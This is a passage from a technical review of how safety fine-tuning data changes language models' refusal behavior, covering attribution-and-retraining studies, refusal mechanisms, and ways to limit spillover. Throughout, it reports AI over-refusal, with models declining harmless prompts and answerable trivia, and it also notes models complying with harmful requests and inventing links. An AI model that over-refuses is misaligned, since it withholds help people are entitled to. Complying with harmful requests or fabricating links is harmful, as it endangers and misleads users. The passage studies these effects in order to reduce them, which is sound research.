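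The survival of the other six behaviors doesn't show that safety examples have no effect on them, either. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* also found that filtering often works poorly, but that swapping responses between teacher models could change behavior when dropping the same prompts did not.

### Rewriting responses

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues compared deleting examples and giving them extra weight with a stronger change, replacing each example's response while keeping its prompt. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mix, with those predicted to strengthen a behavior at the top and those predicted to weaken it at the bottom. They changed 1,600 of the examples, or 2.5 percent, and used the same data order in every run.

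The main target was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, often in the wrong direction. Replacing responses with statements such as "I am unable to provide a useful response" worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
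|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the bottom-ranked examples worked best for three of the four models. Their original responses probably taught the model to answer questions it should have declined, so rewriting them replaced training against abstaining with training toward it. Responses that already abstained left less room for change. The effect generally grew as the team rewrote more examples (800, 1,600, then 3,200), while deleting examples or giving them extra weight showed no consistent pattern.

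The change was fairly specific to the chosen behavior. Abstention rose most on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds the team had used for the ranking. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the chosen examples did not consistently raise abstention more than rewriting random ones. The change also affected some answerable questions. When OLMo 2 7B abstained, it was right to do so 77 percent of the time with the original data, 71 percent with the top-ranked examples rewritten, and 68 percent with the bottom-ranked ones rewritten.

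The smallest model's GSM8K score fell from 38.7 to about 36 percent after the team rewrote responses in its training data. The score fell to about the same level whether the new responses declined to answer or agreed to help, and whether the team chose the examples by influence or at random. Teaching the model to abstain therefore doesn't explain the drop. Replacing useful responses with short templates might have caused it, or the original run may have scored high by chance.

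### Rewriting safety examples

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The next table shows the average of their scores on five tests of harmful requests, where higher means safer, and a separate score for XSTest. With the original data, the model averaged 80.5 on the five safety tests and scored 51.6 on XSTest.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Safety: top | Safety: bottom | Safety: random | XSTest: top | XSTest: bottom | XSTest: random |
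|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 51.6 | 60.0 |
| Double the weight | 78.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 84.9 | 81.8 | 79.7 | 25.2 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Rewrite as agreement | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 25.2 | 42.0 | 44.4 |

Retraining did not confirm the attribution ranking. Removing the examples that supposedly taught refusal lowered the model's safety score by 1.3 points, while removing random examples lowered it by 3.3. Doubling the weight of the top-ranked examples should have made the model safer, but its safety score fell slightly.

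Replacing the top-ranked responses with new refusals raised the safety score by 4.4 points, while making the same change to random examples did not raise it. Replacing the top-ranked responses with ones that agreed to help lowered the score by 35 points. Doing the same to random examples lowered it by 25.6 points, so about three quarters of the drop did not depend on the ranking.

Safety improved, but the XSTest score fell sharply. All the reported XSTest scores are multiples of 1/250, which suggests that they cover only the 250 harmless prompts. If so, the model handled 66 fewer of them correctly. Rewriting random examples the same way lowered the count by only three, so the choice of examples mattered. The top-ranked set may have included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and rewriting helpful answers to those requests as refusals would directly teach the model to over-refuse.

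Rewriting the training responses as agreement led to an equally low score, but this may have been for a different reason. The rewritten responses only said the model was ready to comply and never answered the request. A model that learned to do the same would give useless answers to harmless prompts, and the judge may have marked those answers as failures. Reading the two models' answers would show whether they failed in different ways.

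A successful rewrite shows that a set of prompts is a good place to change a model's behavior, but not that the original responses caused that behavior, because the model also learns something new from the rewritten responses. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction and don't treat rewriting as a test of the original influence estimate.

### Preference data that weakens refusals

Retraining has worked better for tracing how some preference data weakens refusals. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines OLMo 2 7B, which complied after preference training with some harmful requests that it had refused after supervised fine-tuning.

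The researchers averaged the difference between the model's activations on complying and refusing responses to get a direction. They ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected responses pointed in that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused it. When the training data was created, GPT-4o graded the responses and the highest-scoring one became the accepted response.

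The team changed the data in three ways, retrained, and measured harmful answers on 120 separate prompts:

| Change | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with responses from four suspect models | 84% |

The study includes random removal as a control. The probe did best when the team removed 30,000 pairs, but an LLM judge and a gradient-based method both did better than the probe with the smallest removal. Dropping four source models had the largest effect, but it probably removed far more data. Twenty models supplied the responses, so if all appeared equally often, about 37 percent of the pairs would include at least one of the four, compared with the 8 percent removed in the first row.

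These changes had small side effects. Removing pairs did not noticeably affect GSM8K or IFEval scores, while swapping responses slightly lowered the GSM8K score. According to the main text, filtering did not hurt XSTest performance, but according to the appendix, both changes slightly increased over-refusal.

A small increase in unnecessary refusals would make sense. A pair that prefers an answer to a refusal may teach a model to help with a harmful request, but it may also correct an unnecessary refusal. Removing high-ranked pairs deletes some of these corrections and leaves in pairs that encourage unnecessary refusals, such as a low-ranked one whose accepted response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

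Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) found the same problem in the newer Dolci preference data and in Tülu 3's. Preference training improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with certain harmful requests. Editing the data or the training process restored refusals with a similar performance gain. The company sells a platform built on these methods, but Ai2, which publishes the data, also reports that Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual Dolci examples.

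Other side effects were harder to remove. Some preferred responses to requests on sensitive topics included links to resources. After training, the model gave many more links, especially on these topics, and invented most of them. Goodfire's changes only partly fixed this. Examples about sensitive requests can therefore affect a model's accuracy as well as its willingness to help.

### Removing a fifth of Tülu 3

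The preference study removed pairs that visibly favored compliance. *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) looked for SFT examples that weaken safety without appearing harmful. The researchers compared the gradients of all 939,343 Tülu 3 examples with those of 43,469 unsafe responses, then removed the 20 percent of Tülu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

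They trained four models on it, with three seeds each, and ran the same number of trials with a random 20 percent removed. The table compares the two. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests on which an automated attack succeeded. Over-refusal is measured with OR-Bench, and ability is the average of six tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

| Model | Attack success: random | SafeTulu | Over-refusal: random | SafeTulu | Ability: random | SafeTulu |
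|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 52.0 | 37.0 | 69.7 | 65.1 | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.0 | 30.3 | 61.6 | 67.1 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.0 | 41.3 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 21.5 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 7.0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 51.2 | 51.3 |

SafeTulu made all four models harder to attack and did not lower their average ability. It may have slightly increased over-refusal, but these results don't establish that. Compared with random removal, over-refusal was 2.7 to 5.5 points higher for three models and 4.6 points lower for Qwen. Only the 5.5-point increase, for the smaller Llama model, is large relative to the variation between seeds. Compared with training on all the data, over-refusal was higher only for Olmo, by 1.6 points.

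The filter also removed 39 percent of WildJailbreak and 41 percent of WildGuardMix, two of Tülu 3's safety sets. This fits earlier evidence that attribution methods can confuse refusals with unsafe answers. But losing these examples doesn't explain why the models became safer, because an LLM judge removed similar shares of both sets and its filtered data reduced attacks on the three small models much less.

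The effect of filtering depended on how much data was removed. For the smaller Llama model, attack success fell from 38.0 percent with all the data to 35.0, 33.7 and 30.3 percent when the filter removed 5, 10 and 20 percent. It was 39.0 percent when the filter removed 40 percent, so a test at that level alone would have made the ranking look useless. Attack success may have risen because the larger cut removed examples that supported safety.

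Removing the selected fifth as a group worked, but that doesn't show which kinds of example were responsible. In one mathematics set, the removed examples were more likely to contain errors from running code. In another, they were more likely to be arithmetic word problems. The researchers call these patterns suggestive. They propose retraining after removing only the examples with code errors, to test whether ordinary mathematics data can weaken safety.

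### What each test can establish

All the comparisons below need a random control and, for small effects, several seeds.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Delete top-ranked examples | The behavior depends partly on these examples | That they had no effect, if nothing changes, since other examples may teach the same thing |
| Give them more weight | Emphasizing them strengthens the behavior | What would happen without them |
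| Add them to a model trained without them | They can produce the behavior in that model | That they were its main cause in the original model |
| Rewrite their responses | These prompts are effective places to change the behavior | That the original responses caused it |
| Swap accepted and rejected responses | Reversing these preferences changes the behavior | How much comes from losing the old lesson and how much from adding the new one |
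| Remove a whole source | The source contributes to the behavior | Which of its examples matter |
| Plant a known cause and try to remove it | The method can find a cause of that kind | That it can find rarer or more scattered causes |
| Test the retrained models on unrelated inputs | Whether the change affects the behaviors measured | That it has no effect on behaviors nobody measured |

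## What safety examples change inside the model

Retraining can show that safety examples changed a model's behavior, but not which part of a prompt the model now responds to. A model that refuses "How can I kill weeds?" may rely on the word "kill" and ignore "weeds". If safety examples teach that habit, spillover should appear in prompts that contain certain words, whatever the subject.

### Two meanings of "attend"

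Saying that a model attends to a word can mean two things. The narrow meaning concerns attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. A head gives each earlier token j a weight aⱼ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the sum

Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers that the head computes from token j. A model attends more to "kill" in this sense if the weight on "kill" goes up, and in the broader sense if removing or replacing the word would change its response more.

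Safety training can change a word's attention weight without changing its vector vⱼ, or the reverse. For example, the weight on "kill" might stay at 0.2 while the numbers in vⱼ change. The change might also come later, in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately after attention has combined information from several tokens. In both cases, the word would affect the response more without getting more attention weight.

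### Attention weights

There is very little direct evidence on whether safety training changes attention weights. Researchers have rarely, if ever, compared them on the same prompts before and after such training. *SafeKey* (2025) measured attention in two versions of a reasoning model, but both had already had safety training. Both versions gave the request similar attention when writing the sentence that judges whether it is safe. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared models before and after fine-tuning on general instructions, not safety examples. Adding an instruction to a sentence changed attention in the deeper layers more after fine-tuning than before.

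*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) replaced the attention parameters of a safety-trained model with those of its base model, and the result was almost as safe as the original safety-trained model. Disabling certain heads made the model less safe, so its safety depends on them, but pretraining seems to have built them already. Consistent with this, the safety training in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* changed the MLPs most and left the attention parameters comparatively stable, though other training methods might behave differently.

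Studies of finished models also suggest that attention weights play little part in refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added either a harmful word such as "bomb" or a neutral one such as "garden" to the same prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, the harmful words got no more attention than the neutral ones (7.17 against 7.36, summed over 128 heads). The MLPs produced 73 percent of the resulting shift toward refusal, and direct attention to the word produced 1 percent. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that when researchers push a model toward or away from refusing, freezing its attention weights has little effect, while blocking changes to the vⱼ or the MLPs has a large one.

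Safety training probably changes what a model does with a harmful word more than it changes the word's attention weight. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that only 876 of 341,248 neurons in Llama 2 changed their activity much after safety training. But a few neurons can be active on many kinds of prompt, so the effects may still be broad.

### Which words drive a refusal

To measure what a model "attends" to in the broader sense, researchers can score how much each word contributes to a response before and after training, then subtract the first score from the second. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) shows why the subtraction matters with an example in which "headache" had the highest score in a fine-tuned model, but the score of "mild" had risen most. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) found that a Llama 3.1 chat model relied heavily on "dangerous" and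 "explode" in a request for a cake recipe. The paper scored only the finished model, so safety training may not have caused this reliance.

*Refuse without Refusal* has the best evidence that safety data affects which words matter. The researchers trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The safety responses either opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, or gave only the reason. For Llama 3.1, the researchers then measured which words in harmless XSTest prompts most affected the model's uncertainty about its first token, and sorted the results by hand:

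| Most influential words | Trained on reasons only | Trained on stock refusals and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 78 | 7 |
| Risky, such as "kill" | 0 | 48 |
| Meaningless | 1 | 24 |

The difference is very large, but the measure may exaggerate it. If a model has learned stock refusals, its first token shows whether it will refuse, whereas an explanation can begin with "It" whether or not the model refuses. Both models had safety training, so this doesn't compare a model before and after that training.

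A second experiment trained five models, each with a different keyword. In each model's training data, the roughly 51 safety examples that contained its keyword used stock refusals, and the other safety examples gave only reasons. The table gives the percentage of harmless queries that the models answered properly, out of 50 for each keyword.

| Keyword in the query | No stock refusals | Stock refusals for this keyword | Stock refusals for another keyword |
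|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| Kill | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| Money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Steal | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| Shoot | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |

For four of the keywords, the stock refusals affected only harmless queries containing the same word. The exception was money queries, where helpfulness fell by 18 points whichever other keyword came with stock refusals. Training a model to give stock refusals to queries containing "shoot" may therefore have made it less helpful about money. But rates from only 50 queries are noisy, and all these comparisons share one baseline run that may have scored high by chance.

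A single word can change how often a finished model refuses. Zhang's team tested eight models and found that adding one unrelated harmful word to a borderline prompt raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. They also added one of ten words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 ordinary prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. This raised refusals by 37 points more than adding neutral words did. Replacing one word with a harmless synonym lowered refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts by 3 to 28 points. A separate judge model rated only 61 percent of these rewrites as equivalent to the original request, but refusals of those still fell by 2 to 16 points.

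Zhang and colleagues caution that their experiments don't show whether safety training creates this sensitivity. They suggest repeating the measurements at several points during safety training, which would settle the question.

### What a shared refusal direction means for spillover

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal largely depends on a single direction in a model's activations, which different kinds of refused request share. Training a model to refuse requests on one subject can therefore make it refuse requests on another, if the training moves the activations for both along that direction. Whether the model starts refusing a given prompt depends on how far the training moves that prompt's activations and how close the model already was to refusing it.

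Changing a model's activations to make it refuse more seems to have little effect on its arithmetic. When Zhang's team added 1.5 times the average shift from a harmful word to the activations, refusals of borderline prompts rose by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. They also tested Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and its accuracy changed by less than 1 point at every strength they tried.

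*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that MLPs write toward the refusal direction about as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, while some attention heads do so mainly on harmful prompts. The MLPs' contribution resembles the toy model's constant input, which made every refusal example affect every request. Again, the measurements come from a finished model, so this contribution may have existed before safety training.

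The one-step formula gives a more direct prediction. Let m be the log-probability of refusing a harmless prompt minus that of helping. One training step on harmful requests paired with refusals, with average gradient g, changes m by about

η(g_refuse − g_help) · g

where g_refuse and g_help are the loss gradients for refusing the harmless prompt and for answering it. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured such gradients in a Llama 2 chat model. The gradients of different harmful requests were very similar to each other. They also overlapped with those of harmless prompts that look harmful, and more with g_refuse than with g_help, so each step on a refusal should make the model more likely to refuse these near inputs.

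The gradients for harmful requests overlapped little with those for plainly harmless ones, which suggests that safety training mostly doesn't affect inputs very different from its examples. However, Chen and colleagues paired the harmless prompts with helpful answers. Applying the formula also requires the gradient for refusing a harmless prompt, which could overlap more.

### Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution

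In June 2026, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* tried to trace how individual training examples change what a model bases its refusals on. The method has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder splits the hidden states at layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct into 12,288 features. The researchers keep the 75 whose average activity differs most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts, and GPT-5.4-mini labels them.
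2. They fit a linear model that predicts the log-probability of the words "I can't" from those 75 features, over thousands of prompts.
3. They train Llama for one gradient step on a single example, then measure the features and the log-probabilities again.
4. They calculate how the linear model's coefficients would change, and repeat this from the original weights for each of 200 examples, half of them refusals and half helpful answers.

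If X holds the features and Y the log-probabilities, the coefficients are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where λ is a small constant that keeps them from growing too large. A training example can change w through X, by changing how active the features are, or through Y, by changing the tendency to refuse. With one feature, one prompt and λ = 0, w is just y/x. Suppose the feature's activity is 4 and the log-probability is −28, so that w is −7. If training raises the log-probability to −26, w becomes −6.5. If it instead raises the activity to 5, w becomes −5.6. Both count as a shift toward refusal, though refusing became more likely only in the first case.

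One of the 200 examples is a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. It moved these coefficients, among others:

| Feature | Change in coefficient | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or sadistic scenes | +0.298 | 2.9 |
| Characterizing religious or ethnic groups | +0.532 | 2.0 |
| Trivia and everyday productivity | +0.944 | 1.8 |
| Copyright permission | −0.126 | 1.9 |

The z-score compares the change with the changes caused by the other examples. The violence feature stands out most, which is the desired result. But the same step also moved the features for ethnic groups and trivia toward refusal, and the copyright feature toward compliance. The study calls this cross-feature interference and attributes it to the shared weights.

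The copyright result is weaker than it looks. Its z-score is positive although the change is negative, so the average example pushed that feature even further toward compliance. A refusal of a question about penis size moved a feature for basic arithmetic toward refusal by 0.627, but the z-score was only 0.9, so many other examples must have had a similar effect.

#### How far to trust the linear model

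These changes describe the linear model, which predicts Llama's refusals poorly. On a mix of about 1,000 harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for always guessing that Llama would answer. The difference is about 16 prompts, or about one standard error. A much simpler rule, guessing "refuse" for every harmful prompt and "answer" for every harmless one, would be right about 81 percent of the time, since Llama refused 62.7 percent of harmful prompts and 1.2 percent of harmless ones.

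On a balanced set of only harmful prompts, the linear model scored 63.9 percent, clearly above the 50 percent expected by chance. This is evidence that it captures something about why Llama refuses some harmful requests and not others, but spillover concerns harmless requests.

The linear model also has no constant term. Its log-probabilities are around −28 and the features are never negative, so it needs large negative coefficients to reach even the average. If a training example made "I can't" slightly more likely after every prompt, the method would have to record that as changes to many separate features. Some of the apparent interference between subjects may therefore be one general shift toward refusing, which would be a different kind of spillover.

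A log-probability of −28 is a chance of less than one in a trillion, but the study's retraining experiment reports an average probability of 63 percent for the same words on harmful prompts. The two parts of the study probably measured this probability differently.

#### Retraining on the filtered examples

The study then used the method to choose examples to remove. One filter removed 86 examples whose overall effect opposed their purpose. For the other, two people reviewed 48 refusals and removed 34 whose strongest effects were all on irrelevant features or in the wrong direction. A judge model evaluated the start of each model's responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The refusal counts below are calculated from the reported scores.

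| Training data | Refusals in the data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 50% | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 removed by score | 46% | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| 34 removed after review | 40% | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The best filter raised accuracy by 4.5 points over training on all the examples, or nine responses out of 200. The gain was 2.4 points in a second evaluation, based on the probability of "I can't" over 5,000 prompts. By the judge's count, the original model was still slightly more accurate than any retrained model.

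The filters also changed the share of refusals in the training data, and models trained on a smaller share refused fewer harmless prompts. Removing 34 refusals at random might have worked just as well, but the researchers did not run that control. They also trained each model only once. The table is better evidence of spillover than of the method's success. Training on 100 refusals and 100 helpful answers raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 4 to 38.

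### Safety refusals and "I don't know"

Models also decline questions they can't answer. If these refusals use the same direction as safety refusals, safety examples could make a model less likely to answer ordinary factual questions.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find a phone number. The question is unanswerable when the target is fictional and sensitive when the target is real and private. Each of these two versions has a control that the model can answer. Subtracting the hidden states for the controls from those for the refused prompts gives one direction for each kind of refusal.

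The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models at the layer where they matched best. They separated mainly in the last layers, where safety refusals favored words like "illegal" and "privacy" and knowledge refusals favored words like "presently". A classifier trained on safety refusals correctly classified 80 to 86 percent of the knowledge prompts, but one trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58 to 63 percent of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50 percent. These results may overstate the overlap somewhat because the unanswerable questions use templates taken from sensitive requests. For example, a model might refuse to find a fictional person's phone number partly for privacy reasons.

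Son and colleagues also trained three chat models on each kind of refusal, alone and in both orders. Averaging their results over the three models gives:

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Knowledge only | 67.2 | 41.7 | 49.6 | 40.8 | 61.0 |
| Safety only | 60.5 | 57.4 | 44.5 | 38.1 | 37.5 |
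| Knowledge, then safety | 67.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 | 32.6 | 21.9 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 56.1 | 47.0 | 42.3 | 46.0 | 74.9 |

When the models were tuned for safety and then for knowledge, they refused three quarters of the harmless XSTest prompts and nearly half of the trivia questions, and their MMLU scores fell by 11.6 points. Tuning in the reverse order mostly preserved their abilities.

Knowledge tuning alone raised the XSTest refusal rate to 61 percent, so safety examples are not the main cause of the extra refusals. The last stage seems to matter most. The safety data came from FalseReject, a dataset designed to reduce over-refusal, so training on it last could undo some of the caution the model learned from knowledge tuning. Safety data made up only of refusals might not reduce that caution in either order. The drop in MMLU is harder to explain this way, because knowledge tuning alone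 hardly changed that score.

The safety-only row is the most relevant to spillover. Refusals of trivia questions rose from 18 to 38 percent, while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell. In the Llama model, almost all the new trivia refusals replaced correct answers. A developer who checked only XSTest would have concluded that the safety data had made these models less cautious. Each result comes from a single training run, without a control model fine-tuned on ordinary data.

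## How to keep the effects of safety data narrow

A developer who adds safety data has to decide how much to use, which harmless examples to pair with it, how to word the responses, when to train on it, and whether to restrict how it changes the weights. All five decisions affect how much the data changes behavior on unrelated inputs, and most ways of reducing this spillover make the model somewhat less safe or less capable, or require more computing time.

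### How many safety examples to use

Beyond a few thousand examples, more safety data seems to add little. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. After training on 2,400 randomly chosen examples from TRIDENT-Edge, a set of harmful requests, the model gave unsafe responses to 2.3 percent of harmful prompts and refused 52 percent of harmless prompts that look harmful. After training on all 19,000 examples, the rates were 2.0 and 49 percent.

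At smaller amounts of safety data, adding more usually increases over-refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that as safety examples are added, the safety gains shrink and the model refuses more harmless prompts. *DataRx* (2026) found the same general trade-off in three chat models fine-tuned on arithmetic. With one safety dataset, a few examples made attacks succeed much less often, but adding more sometimes made them succeed more often. It therefore makes sense to start with a few hundred examples and stop adding more when safety levels off.

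Careful selection can make a small set of safety examples more effective. Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more common in harmful requests than in ordinary ones, then picked short prompts that together covered as many of these features as possible. Training on 1,200 selected examples gave an average unsafe response rate of 8.9 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for 1,200 random ones. Li and colleagues did not compare over-refusal between these two sets.

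### Contrast examples

A contrast example pairs a helpful answer with a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. For example, "How do I blow up a balloon?" resembles "How do I blow up a house?" Training on both teaches the model to rely on what distinguishes them, as in the toy model.

Li and colleagues made contrast examples with a loop of language models. One rewrites a harmless prompt to look riskier, a safety classifier has to flag the result, and a judge model checks that it is still harmless. A professional reviewer accepted 91 percent of a sample of 200. The team then trained the Llama model on three sets of 2,400 examples:

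| Training set | Unsafe responses (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1 | 56.5 |
| Contrast examples only | 27.4 | 18.1 |
| Half of each | 4.4 | 27.7 |

Contrast examples halved over-refusal but lowered safety by about 2 points. They did not prevent a drop in arithmetic. The half-and-half set and TRIDENT-Edge, which has no contrast examples, both lack ordinary tasks, and training on either one lowered a Llama chat model's GSM8K score from 85.7 to 83.8.

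A developer can also derive contrast examples from the safety set itself, as Xue and colleagues did with their trigger-matched data.

### Contrastive refinement

In March 2026, Lu and colleagues tested a way to use contrast examples before safety training starts:

1. Give the model 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts, and read its hidden states at a middle layer.
2. Train the layers up to that point with a loss that pulls hidden states from the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, most strongly where they are hardest to tell apart. Keep the later layers frozen.
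3. Run the usual safety training, here with 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals.

The method aims to make the gradients of the two kinds of prompt less similar. Take one layer and one token from each prompt. If a and a′ are the layer's inputs, and δ and δ′ are the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs, the dot product of the two weight gradients is

(δ · δ′)(a · a′)

If refinement cuts a · a′ to a third of its previous value and leaves δ · δ′ unchanged, a training step on the harmful prompt affects the harmless one a third as much through that layer.

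The next table compares this method with standard safety training and with adding the XSTest prompts to the training mix. Over-refusal is the average of four tests, which exclude XSTest because its prompts were in the training data. Knowledge is the average of five multiple-choice tests. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model picked the given model over the standard one.

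| Model and training | Safe responses (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Knowledge | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, standard | 72 | 22.5 | 60.2 | 50.0 |
| With XSTest prompts added | 77 | 22.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| With refinement | 81 | 11.8 | 58.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard | 95 | 28.0 | 65.2 | 50.0 |
| With XSTest prompts added | 95 | 22.5 | 64.8 | 49.9 |
| With refinement | 94 | 12.0 | 67.0 | 45.8 |
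| Llama 3 8B, standard | 93 | 18.3 | 64.8 | 50.0 |
| With XSTest prompts added | 91 | 18.3 | 64.6 | 49.7 |
| With refinement | 91 | 8.5 | 61.2 | 46.0 |

Refinement cut over-refusal by about half or more while safety stayed roughly the same or improved. Adding the same prompts to the mix helped only one model. However, 250 prompts would be about 1 percent of it, so a larger share might have worked better.

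Refinement also had side effects. Llama's knowledge score fell 3.6 points, and for both larger models the judge preferred responses from the version with standard training. But refinement seems to have prevented a hidden shift on far inputs. The smallest model's probability of refusing 300 general Alpaca prompts rose sharply during standard training but stayed stable after refinement.

### How many harmless examples to include

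In *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (August 2026), Wu, Tong and colleagues put harmless and harmful requests into the same seven disguises, such as a scene for a novel or a role-playing game. All the versions of one request form an intent group. Since a disguise can hide either kind of request, it is no longer a cue for whether to refuse. Most of the training responses first restate the request without its disguise, then answer or refuse it. The paper also tests different ratios of harmless to harmful examples.

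The team kept 2,250 harmful examples and varied the number of harmless ones. The table shows refusal rates for a Qwen2.5 7B model on disguised or reworded harmful requests and on harmless requests from OR-Bench's hard set.

| Harmless examples per harmful one | Harmless examples | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 22.1 | 25.7 |
| 0.25 | 562 | 40.8 | 75.0 |
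| 0.50 | 1,125 | 47.1 | 49.1 |
| 1.00 | 2,250 | 48.3 | 64.1 |
| 1.50 | 3,375 | 60.3 | 67.1 |
| 1.56 | 3,500 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 2.00 | 4,500 | 48.0 | 58.2 |

Neither column follows a steady trend, and each row comes from a single training run, so the scan isn't enough to identify a best ratio. Most rows also have no ability scores. At a ratio of 1.56, the MMLU score was 67.9, compared with 70.1 before training.

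Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, also found no steady trend when they raised the share of general data in a small Portuguese model's safety training from 10 to 60 percent. The over-refusal curve bent at 40 to 50 percent, so that is a reasonable range to try first.

The kind of harmless example may matter more than the number of examples. The harmless requests in the ratio scan were ordinary Alpaca instructions written as role-playing scenes. They taught the model that such scenes can be harmless, but gave it little practice with the alarming words common in OR-Bench.

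Wu and colleagues got a better balance by changing the training loss. They added one term that keeps the model's preference for refusing or answering consistent however a request is disguised, and another that pushes this preference in opposite directions for harmful and harmless requests. The trained model refused 46.7 percent of the harmful requests and 17.4 percent of the harmless ones, fewer than before training. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.1 points, but its GSM8K score fell from 89.4 to 83.7, meaning it solved about 75 fewer of the 1,319 problems.

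### How to write the responses

The wording of refusals has a large effect on near inputs. *Refuse without Refusal* trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same 256 harmful requests with different responses:

| Training response | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) | Harmful prompts answered, MaliciousInstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39 | 2 |
| Reason, then a stock refusal | 60 | 4 |
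| Stock refusal alone | 48 | 2 |
| Reason alone | 71 | 6 |
| Reason alone, in general terms | 66 | 2 |
| Reason alone, naming the requested act | 80 | 5 |

The best responses explain what is wrong with the particular request and leave out the stock phrase, though they lower safety by a few points on this test. Repetition seems to cause much of the refusal of harmless prompts. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44 percent of them, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal statements raised the share answered from 39 to 55 percent.

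For reasoning models, developers can also have the model rewrite the responses in its own words, which reduced the safety tax in earlier experiments.

### Whether to mix or train in stages

Mixing in ordinary data limits the damage to other abilities, but it can weaken the safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, adding 10,000 general examples to 10,000 safety examples lowered a Qwen model's score for resisting jailbreaks from 90.5 to 70.4.

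The evidence on staged training is less clear. Wu and colleagues first trained a model on disguised harmful and harmless requests, then on the same harmful examples together with plain harmless requests. This model refused 63.7 percent of the harmful test requests and 56.0 percent of the harmless ones. A model trained on all the same data at once refused 54.0 and 46.8 percent, so staging increased both correct refusals and over-refusal.

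Reversing the stages gave 22.2 and 31.3 percent, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that the order matters. But the resulting model's safety scores are almost identical to the untrained model's on all six tests, so the run may have failed. Son and colleagues provide better evidence that order can matter. When they trained on two kinds of refusal, the order affected the model's general ability.

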